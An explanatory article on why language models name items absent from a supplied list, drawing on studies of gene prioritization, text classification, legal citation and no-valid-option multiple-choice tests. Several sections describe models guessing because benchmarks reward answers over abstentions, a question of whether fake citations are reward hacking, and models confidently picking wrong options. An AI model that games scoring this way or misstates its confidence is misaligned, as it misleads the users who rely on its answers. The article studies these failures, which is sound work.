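# Why language models name items that are not on the list they were given

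## What an outside name is, and how a model answers from a list

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People often use one to choose from a fixed list, such as the candidate genes in a patient's file, a hospital's billing codes, a shop's products, or the columns of a database. Such a list is a closed candidate list, meaning that it is finite and only the answers on it are valid. Usually the model picks an item from the list, but sometimes it writes an outside name, which is a name that refers to nothing on the list.

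Genetic diagnosis gives an example. After sequencing a patient with a rare disease and filtering the results, doctors may still have tens to hundreds of suspect variants. *The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization* (Kafkas, Abdelhakim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models rank the affected genes. Each prompt described a patient's symptoms and listed 5 to 100 genes, one of them the known cause. In one version, the researchers instructed the model to include "only the user provided genes and not any other gene". Some of the rankings included genes that were not on the list.

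### Spelling out an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is often a single token, while a gene symbol such as KMT2D may take several. The model starts from a prompt, which here contains the instructions, the symptoms and the list, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software running the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. At a "temperature" setting of 0, the software always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures it draws at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often, so the same prompt can yield different answers.

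The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step. Kasliwal and Singh (2026), in *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation*, who sort customer messages and reviews at eBay, use the standard formula:

P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁, X)

Here X is the input and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer Y. Suppose a model writes KMT2D as four tokens, K, MT, 2 and D, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.90. The whole name then has a probability of about 0.84. At the last step, all the other tokens have a combined probability of 0.10. One of them is A, which would complete the name of a different real gene, KMT2A.

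The conventional classifier that Kasliwal and Singh tested works differently, with one output for each permitted topic. It turns a message into a row of numbers h, and for each topic i it computes σ(Wᵢ·h), where Wᵢ is that topic's set of weights and σ maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. With 112 topics, it produces 112 scores, so even a wrong answer is on the list. Their language models instead choose each token from about 130,000, and the 112 topic names are only a few of the sequences those tokens can form.

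This freedom is useful because adding a topic to the classifier means retraining its output layer, whereas a language model's architecture can stay as it is. The largest language model also did better on conversations between buyers and sellers, scoring 0.54 against the classifier's 0.41 on a measure of accuracy that gives rare topics the same weight as common ones. The drawback appeared when Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025), in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, had language models label news articles and web pages. They asked only for a digit standing for a label, but several models still occasionally returned a label that did not exist. The conventional classifiers in the same trial could not do this, since they output probabilities only for the predefined classes.

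### Two sources for one answer

A model's probabilities come from its training, which *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides into three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, and so acquires grammar and much knowledge about the world. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on pairs of instructions and suitable responses. Finally, reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts it towards responses that people prefer. The model's training memory is what it has learned in these stages, as opposed to what its prompt contains.

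A model that is given a list may still need its training memory. In *Survey and Improvement Strategies for Gene Prioritization with Large Language Models*, Neeley, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave models a patient's symptoms and a list of gene symbols, with no information about what the genes do. They told the models to use whatever was available on gene function, reported variants and animal studies, all of which had to come from training. The models therefore had to take the names from the prompt and the reasons for ranking them from training memory, though they generated both through the same token probabilities. Genes with more submissions to ClinVar, a public archive of human genetic variants, tended to rank higher, which the researchers attributed to heavier coverage of those genes in the literature and the training data.

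Grounding means putting the relevant source or list into the prompt so that the model can answer from it. If the source is too large to fit, a search step called retrieval can pick out the passages or candidates to include. Google Cloud tells its customers that grounding "reduces the chances of inventing content", which is much weaker than a guarantee.

### What can come back

One prompt that Neeley and colleagues published describes a patient with developmental delay, weak muscle tone, poor growth, a malformed aortic valve, a duplicated urinary collecting system and an unusual facial shape. It lists five genes: CASD1, NEO1, PASD1, ZNF560 and KMT2D. Suppose KMT2D is the cause. The first five rows below are possible replies to a request for the most likely gene, and the last two are possible replies to a request to rank all five.

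| Result | Example of an answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Right pick | KMT2D | On the list and correct |
| Wrong pick | NEO1 | On the list but not the cause |
| Real but absent name | KDM6A | A real human gene that is not among the five |
| Invented name | KMT2X | Looks like a gene symbol but belongs to no gene |
| Abstention | "None of these" | Declines to choose |
| Omission | KMT2D, NEO1, CASD1, PASD1 | ZNF560 is missing |
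| Duplication | KMT2D, NEO1, KMT2D, CASD1, PASD1, ZNF560 | KMT2D appears twice |

A wrong pick from the list is not an outside name, so a count of outside names will miss it however harmful it is. A real gene that is not on the list, such as KDM6A, would be counted but would pass a lookup in a gene database. KDM6A even suits the patient, because variants in either KMT2D or KDM6A can cause Kabuki syndrome. Huang and colleagues distinguish errors of factuality, where the output conflicts with the world or has no basis in it, from errors of faithfulness, where it departs from the user's instructions or the supplied text. Naming KDM6A is an error of faithfulness only, while naming KMT2X is an error of both kinds.

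Actual answers do not always fit these categories. Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, asked models for court cases relevant to a legal problem and compared the replies with the cases cited in a real judicial opinion. Reviewers then sorted a sample of the unmatched citations into nonexistent cases, garbled references to real cases, irrelevant real cases, and real cases that might well have been relevant although the court had not cited them. The garbled references are hard to classify. Whether "KMT-2D" is an outside name or a misspelt correct pick depends on the matcher, the rule or program that decides whether a written name refers to an item on the list.

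Chen and colleagues count an answer as an abstention only if it states that the model cannot identify or verify the case, or is uncertain about it, and offers no specific case as the answer, so an expression of doubt followed by a name does not count. Abstaining can also be a mistake. "None of these" is wrong when KMT2D is on the list, and would be right only if the cause were missing from the five. Permission to abstain may also have no effect. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, to give a date only if known. In three attempts in May 2025, the model gave three different wrong dates.

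The share of names a model omits rises quickly as the list gets longer. When Neeley and colleagues had a late-2023 version of GPT-4 rank five genes, essentially all of them appeared in the answers. With 25 genes, 96 to 98% appeared, depending on the group of patients, and with 50 genes only 52 to 60% did. The causal gene was absent from 18 to 33% of the 50-gene rankings. A second model had reformatted each answer before the count, so some of the genes may have been lost in that step. Errors can also combine. A five-line ranking with KDM6A in place of ZNF560 contains both an outside name and an omission, and a duplicate near the top pushes every gene below it down a rank.

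### Whether the model sees the list

In the gene-ranking studies of Kafkas and Neeley, the prompt contains every permitted name, so anyone can find an outside name by comparing the answer with the prompt.

Other systems run a search step before the model sees the list. *aiDIVA*, a diagnostic system for rare diseases, first ranks a patient's genes by other methods, then sends the top ten from each of three rankings to the language model GPT-4o in three separate queries. *LA-MARRVEL* similarly has a language model reorder genes that an earlier program has retrieved. The model therefore sees only part of the full list, and the right answer may be missing from that part. If the causal gene ranked eleventh, a model that named it from training memory would give an outside name that was also the correct diagnosis. That answer would be wrong if scored against the ten genes in the prompt but right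 if scored against all of the patient's candidate genes, so a study of such a system has to state which list it used.

Sometimes the list used to check a model's answers is not in the prompt. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) gave models the 30 most recent items in a user's history, asked for ten recommendations, and checked the replies against catalogues of 62,423 films, 150,346 local businesses and 890,874 toys and games. A real toy missing from the catalogue counts as an outside name, although the model had no way to check. The gene prompts in *Assessing the Utility of Large Language Models for Phenotype-Driven Gene Prioritization* (2024) describe a patient and ask for a number of possible genes to test, without supplying any candidates. If every real gene is a permitted answer, only invented genes count as outside names.

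Rates from these three situations are not directly comparable, because an outside name means something different in each and because models differ in what they do well. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested the same models separately on answering from training memory, with a search tool, and from a supplied document. From memory, OpenAI's o3 was right 57.1% of the time and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 30.7%. With a supplied document, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better, scoring 69.9% to o3's 36.2%. These are accuracy scores on different sets of questions, not outside rates, but they are a good reason not to predict how a model behaves with a list in the prompt from how it behaves without one.

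### Rates per answer and per name

The outside rate is the share of output that is not on the list, and it can be calculated in two ways. The per-name rate is the share of all names the model wrote that are outside names. The per-answer rate is the share of answers that contain at least one outside name. Research on image captions uses the same pair of rates. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced one rate for the share of mentioned objects that are not in the picture and another for the share of sentences that mention such an object. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still reports both, but its second rate is the share of whole captions rather than sentences.

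The share of names that are outside the list can be much lower than the share of answers that contain one. If each name has an independent probability p of being outside the list, an answer of n names contains at least one outside name with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.2%, that probability is about 1.0% for five names, 3.9% for 20 and 18% for 100, even though the model is equally reliable per name in all three cases.

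Outside names may not occur independently of one another. In 1,000 answers of 20 names each, a per-name rate of 0.2% means 40 outside names. If those names are spread over 40 different answers, 4% of answers contain an outside name. If they fill two answers completely, perhaps because the model stopped using the list, only 0.2% do. Converting between the per-name and per-answer rates therefore requires knowing how long the answers were and how the outside names were distributed among them.

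Published figures use both units. Kafkas and colleagues report the share of answers with one or more extra genes, pooled over lists of 5 to 100, while Ravikumar reports the share of recommended titles that are not in the catalogue. Chen and colleagues count only answers that scored 40 or less out of 100. Their "misleading answer rate" is the share of those answers that named a specific case or citation instead of abstaining. The rate exceeds 94% for 20 of the 21 models they tested, but a model that failed on only ten questions out of a thousand, and named a case each time, would have a rate of 100%.

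## Theory: why a list in the prompt does not rule out other names

A list in the prompt is one more input to the calculation that produces the next token. It can make the listed names far more likely than all others, but it does not rule the others out.

### What the softmax function allows

At each step, the model turns the text so far into a row of numbers and multiplies it by a large matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. As *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) sets out, the softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. For token i with logit zᵢ:

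pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, because the exponential of any finite number is greater than zero. (Computers round a probability to exactly zero only when the token's logit is about 100 or more below the highest.) A list in the prompt changes the gaps between logits. If the first token of a listed name has a logit 3 higher than the first token of an absent one, it is e³, or about 20, times as probable. With a gap of 7, it is about 1,100 times as probable. No finite gap rules out the absent name, but constrained decoding does, because at each step the software blocks every token that cannot lead to a permitted answer.

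Training discourages probabilities close to zero. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, point out that when a word appears in the training text, the model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that word. This loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so wrongly ruling a word out adds far more loss than giving it a small probability. They therefore describe a language model as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution over the whole vocabulary.

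This does not yet explain a name like KDM6A. If a fifth of the probability were spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, each would get 0.0004%, and the stray tokens would mostly produce gibberish. Kalai and Vempala (2023) similarly argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that gives every string some probability must sometimes produce falsehoods, but perhaps very rarely. At temperature 0, a token is chosen only if it has the highest probability. Something has to concentrate probability on a few plausible names that are not on the list, and the obvious candidate is the model's memory of its training data.

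### A mixture of list and memory

The following formula illustrates how memory could do this, but nobody has measured such a mechanism in this form.

P(name) = (1 − w) × P_list(name) + w × P_memory(name)

P_list depends on how well each listed candidate fits the evidence in the prompt, and is zero for names absent from the list. P_memory is the probability that the model would give a given name without a list, and w is the weight on memory. Suppose w is 0.1 and P_memory is 0.8 for one absent gene, with the other 0.2 spread thinly over many more absent genes.

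If 20 candidates look equally good, each has a P_list of 0.05 and a final probability of 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%. The absent gene gets 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%, which makes it the most likely single answer even though the listed genes together get 90%. If one candidate instead has a P_list of 0.9, it gets 81%, well above the absent gene's 8%.

This is the theoretical case for uncertainty as a trigger, but it has a catch. The absent gene has the same 8% in both situations, and only its rank has changed. Whether uncertainty raises the outside rate therefore depends on how the software chooses. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Treating each name as a single token, the share of answers that name an absent gene is:

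| Temperature | 20 equally good candidates | One candidate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At temperature 1, the model's uncertainty among the listed candidates does not affect how often it names the absent gene. At temperature 0, that uncertainty determines whether the model names it. The absent gene already ranks first with 12 candidates, so the model also names it when there are 20.

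Doubt about the list is not sufficient, however, for an outside name to rank first. If the absent gene got 0.3 from memory rather than 0.8, it would end up with 3% and rank below all 20 candidates. Doubt is also not necessary. The outside name can rank first even when the list and memory each point firmly to one gene. With w at 0.6, the absent gene gets 48% and a candidate that fits at 0.9 gets only 36%.

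Common sampling settings would not remove the absent gene either. Hewitt and colleagues discuss "top-p" sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens that together reach a chosen total and sets the probability of the rest to zero. With a total of 95%, the absent gene is kept in both situations, because the cut depends on probability, not on whether a gene is on the list. Spelling can help, though. If all 20 candidates belonged to the ZNF family and began with the same token, that token would have a probability of 90% against the absent gene's 8%, and at temperature 0 the answer would start with ZNF.

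Some systems add the two sources together. For example, kNN-LM, whose formula *MLP Memory* (2025) restates, looks up stored text similar to the current passage and averages the next-token probabilities found there with the language model's own. An ordinary language model has no such step. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that the sources are closer to being multiplied in the models they examined, where a token's probability is roughly proportional to its overall frequency in the training text, raised to some exponent, times a factor that depends on the context.

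Whether the contributions of memory and context are added or multiplied matters for names outside the list. In a sum, memory's contribution remains however badly the name fits the prompt, whereas in a product the context can reduce it. If the absent token is 100 times as common as the listed one, and the context favours the listed one by 1,000 to 1, then an exponent of 1 on the frequency ratio still leaves the listed token ahead by 10 to 1. An exponent of 0.5 leaves it ahead by 100 to 1.

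Liu and colleagues also found that the exponent varies. It fell as a Wikipedia passage went on, jumped when they spliced in a different article, and stayed high when they shuffled the words. It was larger after the vague opening "In this world" than after "In the Louvre". If the weight on gene memory behaved the same way, weak evidence would both level the candidates and raise w, and uncertainty would then increase the outside rate at every temperature. It is far from certain that it does, because their measure concerns the general frequency of tokens, which favours commas and words like "the", not well-known genes. Other researchers have located directions inside models that shift answers between prompt and memory, though *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) notes that this leaves open whether an unedited model uses them to choose.

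### Why models guess

When 20 candidates look alike, abstaining may be the sensible reply. Kalai and Vempala offered a statistical reason why a model might answer wrongly instead. They considered arbitrary facts that a model can't work out from any rule, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. They proved that a calibrated model, roughly one whose probabilities match how often things occur, must state falsehoods at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data.

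*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the earlier result to prompts and to answers of "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain in such cases but often does not, for reasons given in the paper's second argument.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect this score if it answers:

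p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ

This is greater than zero only when p exceeds λ/(1+λ). A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75% and a penalty of 9 above 90%. With no penalty, any chance of being right makes a guess better than abstaining. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that the paper reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers who select and tune models for high scores on such tests will end up with models that guess.

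The later version of the paper, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, includes evidence that instructions about guessing and penalties affect how often models decline to answer. Given 4,326 short factual questions without a scoring rule, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% and got 20.8% wrong. When prompted to make its best guess, it declined 1.5% and got 76.7% wrong, while its right answers rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%. Four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but with penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

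*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested the incentive on multiple-choice medical questions by changing the reward for "I don't know" during training. Granite-3.3-2B, a small model, almost never abstained when the reward was −0.5 and abstained on every question when it was 0.3. At a reward of 0.3, Qwen-3-4B abstained on 41.0% of questions and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but it also gave fewer right answers.

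These results support the incentive argument as an explanation of when models guess, but they do not show how much of the guessing comes from incentives and how much from missing knowledge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and his co-authors name both causes but do not separate them empirically.

### Why incentives stop at the edge of the list

If the scoring follows the visible list, a guess from outside it is certain to be wrong. In the earlier example of 20 equally good candidates, with no penalty for errors, picking one at random scores 0.05 points on average, while abstaining and naming KDM6A both score 0. With a penalty of 1, abstaining still scores 0, a random pick averages −0.90 and KDM6A scores −1. KDM6A is never the best choice, so incentives alone should produce wrong picks from the list or abstentions, depending on the penalty, but no outside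 names.

The incentive to guess does not by itself explain why a model names a gene that is not on the list. The model must also fail to follow the list, and it could plausibly learn to do so from open questions. The best-known gene that fits the symptoms is often the right answer to an open question, and a model rewarded for naming it there could carry the habit over to a closed list. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* counts a mismatch between training and test prompts among the general causes of error.

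Kalai and Vempala wrote in 2023 that there is "no clear statistical argument" why a model must invent things when it works from a supplied source, since one can check the output against the source and discard the failures. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a formal version of this argument. If an answer makes finitely many claims and a procedure can decide whether each belongs to the permitted evidence, then a procedure can decide whether the whole answer is grounded. For a gene list, the procedure compares the names in the answer with those on the list, so it does not catch a wrong choice that is on the list.

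In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) treat a model as a memory too small to hold all the facts in its training data. They prove that, under their measure of error, the best use of the limited space is to assign high confidence to the facts and the same confidence to some falsehoods. They note that supplying the information from outside the model removes this limit. This cause of hallucination should therefore largely disappear when the list is in the prompt.

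Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, link hallucination to the probability that a model assigns to statements absent from its training data. Their framework does not include a prompt, and it defines a fact as anything that the source of the training data could produce. Under that definition, an invented name such as KMT2X is a hallucination, but a real gene such as KDM6A is not.

The 2025 theory does cover prompts, so one can apply it to a list by counting every absent gene as an error. Its central inequality is then:

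outside rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (listed genes ÷ absent genes) − δ

The misclassification rate measures how badly the model's probabilities separate valid answers from randomly drawn errors, and δ measures miscalibration. In the mixture with 20 equal candidates, the model gives too much probability to a single absent gene. A random draw from the roughly 20,000 human genes would almost never hit that gene, so the misclassification rate is nearly zero. The other two terms then bring the guaranteed minimum below zero, so the theorem is correct but gives no information about the mixture's actual outside rate, which is 10% at temperature 1.

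Research on choosing between named options tends to assume that the answer will be one of them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) models an answer as a weighted sum over the associations that a prompt activates, with more weight for those that are frequent in training. One example is the question of which physicist, Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein, did not formulate special relativity, where the link between relativity and Einstein can outweigh the word "not".

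The eight model configurations tested gave wrong answers to between 2.5% and 37.2% of 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists, often after answering correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. This is good evidence that associations from training can override a prompt even when the model has the knowledge it needs. But the theory describes only errors in which the model picks the wrong one of the two candidates in the prompt, because its first assumption gives negligible weight to any other candidate.

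### What has to be added

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a closely parallel error. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The right answer was in the prompt, so missing knowledge cannot be the cause. The paper attributes the error to a poor model, because the text reaches DeepSeek-V3 as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, gets it right. Naming an item that is not on the list likewise requires some failure to use what is in the prompt, and at least two such failures could explain it.

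The first explanation is imperfect copying. Suppose the model has settled on KMT2D and has a 99.9% chance of getting each of the last three tokens right. About 0.3% of answers will then contain a slip, such as KMT2A, no matter how clear the diagnosis is. If copying errors are the main cause, names from outside the list should look like listed ones and appear more often when names are long or easily confused. Uncertainty about the right answer should have little effect.

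The second is weak attention to the rule. The model may use the list as a hint about the kind of answer wanted, then answer the medical question from memory. In that case, names from outside the list should mostly be real, well known and suited to the patient, like KDM6A. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes the general fault as output that comes from a model's learned distribution but is presented as if the supplied evidence supported it. In the mixture, this fault corresponds to a large w.

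Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account and would instead attribute the error to the transformer, the type of network behind these models. They argue that a transformer only continues patterns in text and cannot detect that a claim lacks support. In their view, no change of reward can fix this, and reliable answers need an external check.

They are right that nothing in the architecture prevents a model from giving a name outside the list, and comparing the answer with the list is the kind of check they recommend. Their claim that a model cannot decline to answer without outside help is too strong, since changing Granite's reward taught it to decline every question. They also hold that the architecture makes hallucination inevitable, but this does not establish whether outside names appear in one answer in ten or one in a million.

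### What the theory predicts

If the software samples from the model's probabilities without a filter, the outside rate is above zero for every list. At temperature 0, the rate is exactly zero if no name missing from the list ever ranks first. The rate should rise as the candidates become harder to tell apart, if either the temperature is below 1 or the model relies more on memory when the evidence is weak. It should rise most when the model's memory strongly favours one name that is not on the list. Experiments can create this condition by removing the right answer from the list.

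The theory does not supply the size of the rate. In the mixture, that depends on w, and no argument here fixes its value. With memory still giving one absent gene 0.8, the results range widely:

| Weight on memory (w) | Probability of the absent gene | Equally good candidates needed before it ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.08% | 1,249 |
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 124 |
| 0.1 | 8% | 12 |
| 0.3 | 24% | 3 |

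At temperature 0, a model choosing from a list of 100 would never name this gene if w were 0.001, but a model choosing from a list of three could name it if w were 0.3.

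## Experiments in which no candidate is right

Researchers can make a model more likely to name something that isn't on the list by removing the right answer. They take a multiple-choice question, delete or replace the correct option, and ask the model. The model can then abstain, pick a wrong option, or name something that isn't listed, possibly the answer they removed.

An experiment can detect outside names only if the reply format allows them. Suppose a prompt lists NEO1, CASD1, PASD1 and ZNF560 as options A to D, and the real cause, KMT2D, is missing. A model that replies with a gene symbol can still write KMT2D, but one that has to reply with a letter cannot, even if it has worked out that KMT2D is the cause. Most multiple-choice studies ask for a letter, so they can count abstentions and wrong picks but not outside names.

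### Wrong picks when the answer is missing

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 language models on questions from MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on 57 subjects, after replacing the correct option with "None of the above". The average score fell from 0.738 on the original questions to 0.350 on the altered ones. When "None of the above" replaced a wrong option instead, the average was 0.674, so most of the drop came from having to reject all the other options rather than from the phrase itself. DeepSeek-V3 did best, falling from 0.908 to 0.657, while Claude 3 Haiku fell from 0.802 to 0.206, below the 0.25 expected from random guessing.

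Some questions still have a defensible answer after the correct option is removed. One MMLU question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. Without the correct option, "a fetus", "an embryo" looks reasonable. The researchers used GPT-4o to screen out such questions, but it agreed with human annotators on only 72.4% of a sample of 200, so the researchers may have counted some defensible answers as errors.

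The fall ranged from 18% in college mathematics to 66% in business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem and find that no option matches it, whereas in ethics it has to compare the options with each other. They also measured GPT-4o-mini's confidence. Its score fell from 0.892 to 0.487, but when it answered without reasoning first, the probability it gave to its chosen option fell by only about 0.03 on average.

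In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) applied the same test to legal research. The questions come from US court opinions that cite an earlier case and describe its holding, the point of law it decided. The model has to pick the missing description from five candidates. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the holdings applies, and in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. The first six models in this table write text, while Jev, a "decision model", returns a probability for each option.

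| Model | Wrong picks when no holding was right | Abstentions when one was right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Jev 1.14 | 30.1% | 26.2% |

The second column of figures is as important as the first, because a model can avoid wrong picks by abstaining often. Jev made the fewest wrong picks in the table but rejected the list in about a quarter of the cases where the right holding was on it. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made even fewer (21.8%) before any extra training, but only because it abstained on most questions, including 58.1% of those with a right answer. The text-writing models tend to abstain too little, much as medical coding models often fail to return an empty answer when no code applies. These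 were mostly small, cheap models running at their lowest reasoning settings, so the rates may not apply to the strongest systems.

A further test by Demir suggests that some of the models remembered the holdings he had removed. Shown only the citation of the earlier case, with none of the surrounding passage, Gemini picked the right holding 74.4% of the time, against 20% for random guessing. Recognising a holding among five is easier than recalling it unaided, but Gemini probably had some memory of many of them. In theory, a model is most likely to name something outside the list when the answer it remembers is not on it. The models could not do so here because the software restricted each reply to one of the six option keys.

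### How much uncertainty explains

A model that picks a wrong option on an altered question may never have known the answer. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, checked for this by first asking ten-option mathematics questions three times each in their original form. They then removed the correct option and let the model pick one of the other nine or write ABSTAIN. They discarded questions with a second defensible answer (such as 15:60 where the official answer was 1:4), which left 1,118 questions.

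Their main results cover nine models, which made wrong picks on between 9.9% and 52.2% of these questions. They report the rate for all questions and for those that a model had answered correctly all three times. From these figures one can work out the approximate rate for the remaining questions, which the model did not reliably know:

| Model | Wrong picks, reliably solved questions | Wrong picks, other questions | Share of all wrong picks that fell on reliably solved questions |
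|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 9.1% | about 19% | about 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | about 49% | about 85% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.6% | about 72% | about 82% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 45.5% | about 65% | about 57% |

A model is more likely to pick a wrong option when it doesn't know the answer. GPT-5-mini did so nearly four times as often on questions it did not reliably solve, although there were only 50 of those. Most of its wrong picks still came from questions it could solve, because there were far more of them. Reliably solving a question doesn't always mean that the model is certain of the answer, since it may have solved the question by elimination and be less sure once the correct option is removed.

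In two replies that Kim and Jung published, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option with no sign that it doubted the answer it had worked out. In one, it summed an infinite series to about 1.58198, noted that the closest remaining option was 1.618, and picked that. In the other, it worked out that the answer was 3 and noted that 3 was not among the choices. It then recalled a related theorem whose answer is 6, decided that 6 must be the intended answer, and picked it. The model had worked out the right answer both times, and could have given it as an answer outside the list if the format had not led it to pick an option.

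In a pilot for the legal study, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence with each answer. The model picked a holding in 60% of the cases where none was right, and its stated confidence in those picks averaged 0.91. Stated confidence is weak evidence of a model's internal state, but a user who relied on it would have had little warning that these answers were wrong.

The wording of the instructions mattered much more than the size of the penalty. Kim and Jung told the models that a right answer earned 4 points, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer cost 0.5, 1 or 2 points. On the reliably solved questions, changing the penalty moved no model's wrong-pick rate by more than 1.5 percentage points. The instruction about when to abstain had a larger effect:

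| Model | Scoring rule only | "Abstain if unsure" | "Abstain if no option is correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

The column headings paraphrase the instructions. Telling a model to abstain when unsure made little difference to Gemini and made GPT-4.1-mini worse, so doubt about the answer was probably not the main problem. Telling the models that the list might contain no right answer helped all six that Kim and Jung tested this way, which suggests that they had tended to answer as if it contained one.

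The results on penalties are weak evidence against the argument that models guess because tests reward guessing. With 4 points for a right answer, picking an option raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds 11%, 20% or 33%, depending on the penalty. A model that wrongly believed an option was right would therefore usually pick it under all three penalties. Every version of the prompt also stated a penalty, so the experiment cannot show whether models behave differently when none is stated.

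The same data give a rough upper limit on how often models answered with a name that was not on the list. Kim and Jung excluded completed replies that did not end in a permitted letter or ABSTAIN, and this group should include any reply that gave an outside name as its final answer. Such replies made up at most 2.7% of the total for each of the nine main models, so outside answers were rare when the prompt required a letter. However, a further 21% of Qwen3-8B's replies were incomplete.

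### What an abstention means

Abstentions, like wrong picks, can occur without uncertainty. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2026), Ling, Liu and colleagues gave three models logic problems whose answer was either true or false. With "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had a similar effect. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

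When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% right. The researchers conclude that the models could answer these problems but declined to. This is only partly convincing, because guessing alone would get 50% right. A model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 67%, so many of the abstentions may have reflected real doubt. Abstentions also became more common as the problems required more steps.

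On ordinary four-option questions, the same addition had little effect, and the models chose "Unknown" at most 7.4% of the time. Abstention rates therefore depend on the format as well as on what the model knows. Tam and colleagues found that wording also matters. When they changed "None of the above" to "Answer not found", a small Llama model's score on questions where that option was correct fell from 0.323 to 0.134.

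Training can also improve a model's score when no candidate is right, but lower it when one is. Tam and colleagues trained another version of Llama to prefer right answers over wrong ones on questions that included "None of the above". Its score rose from 0.285 to 0.577 when that option was correct, but fell from 0.641 to 0.547 when it was wrong.

### Invention without a list

Before most of these experiments were run, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) proposed in *From Loops to Oops* that repetition, rambling text and hallucination are "fallback behaviours" that models show when they lack knowledge. They tested this by asking for more facts than exist. One prompt began a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. A model that continued the list had to repeat itself, invent something or change the subject.

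Small models mostly repeated earlier items. Larger ones gave more correct items but also more false ones. Within a single answer, Pythia-12B, an open model, almost always gave correct items first, then false ones, and finally repetitions. We would expect this order if a model starts inventing items when it can't recall any more correct ones.

In the version closest to a question with no right answer, the researchers invented the subject. For example, they asked for 25 manga by an artist they called Haru Tanemura. The Pythia models never abstained. False items made up about 15% of the answers from models with fewer than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and over 30% from larger ones.

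Asking for certainty did not help much either. Ivgi and colleagues told models trained to follow instructions to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they could recall no more. Nearly all produced more false items than before. The researchers gave models without that training three examples of lists that stopped at the right point. Llama 2 and Llama 3 then changed the subject far more often, but the share of false items still grew with model size.

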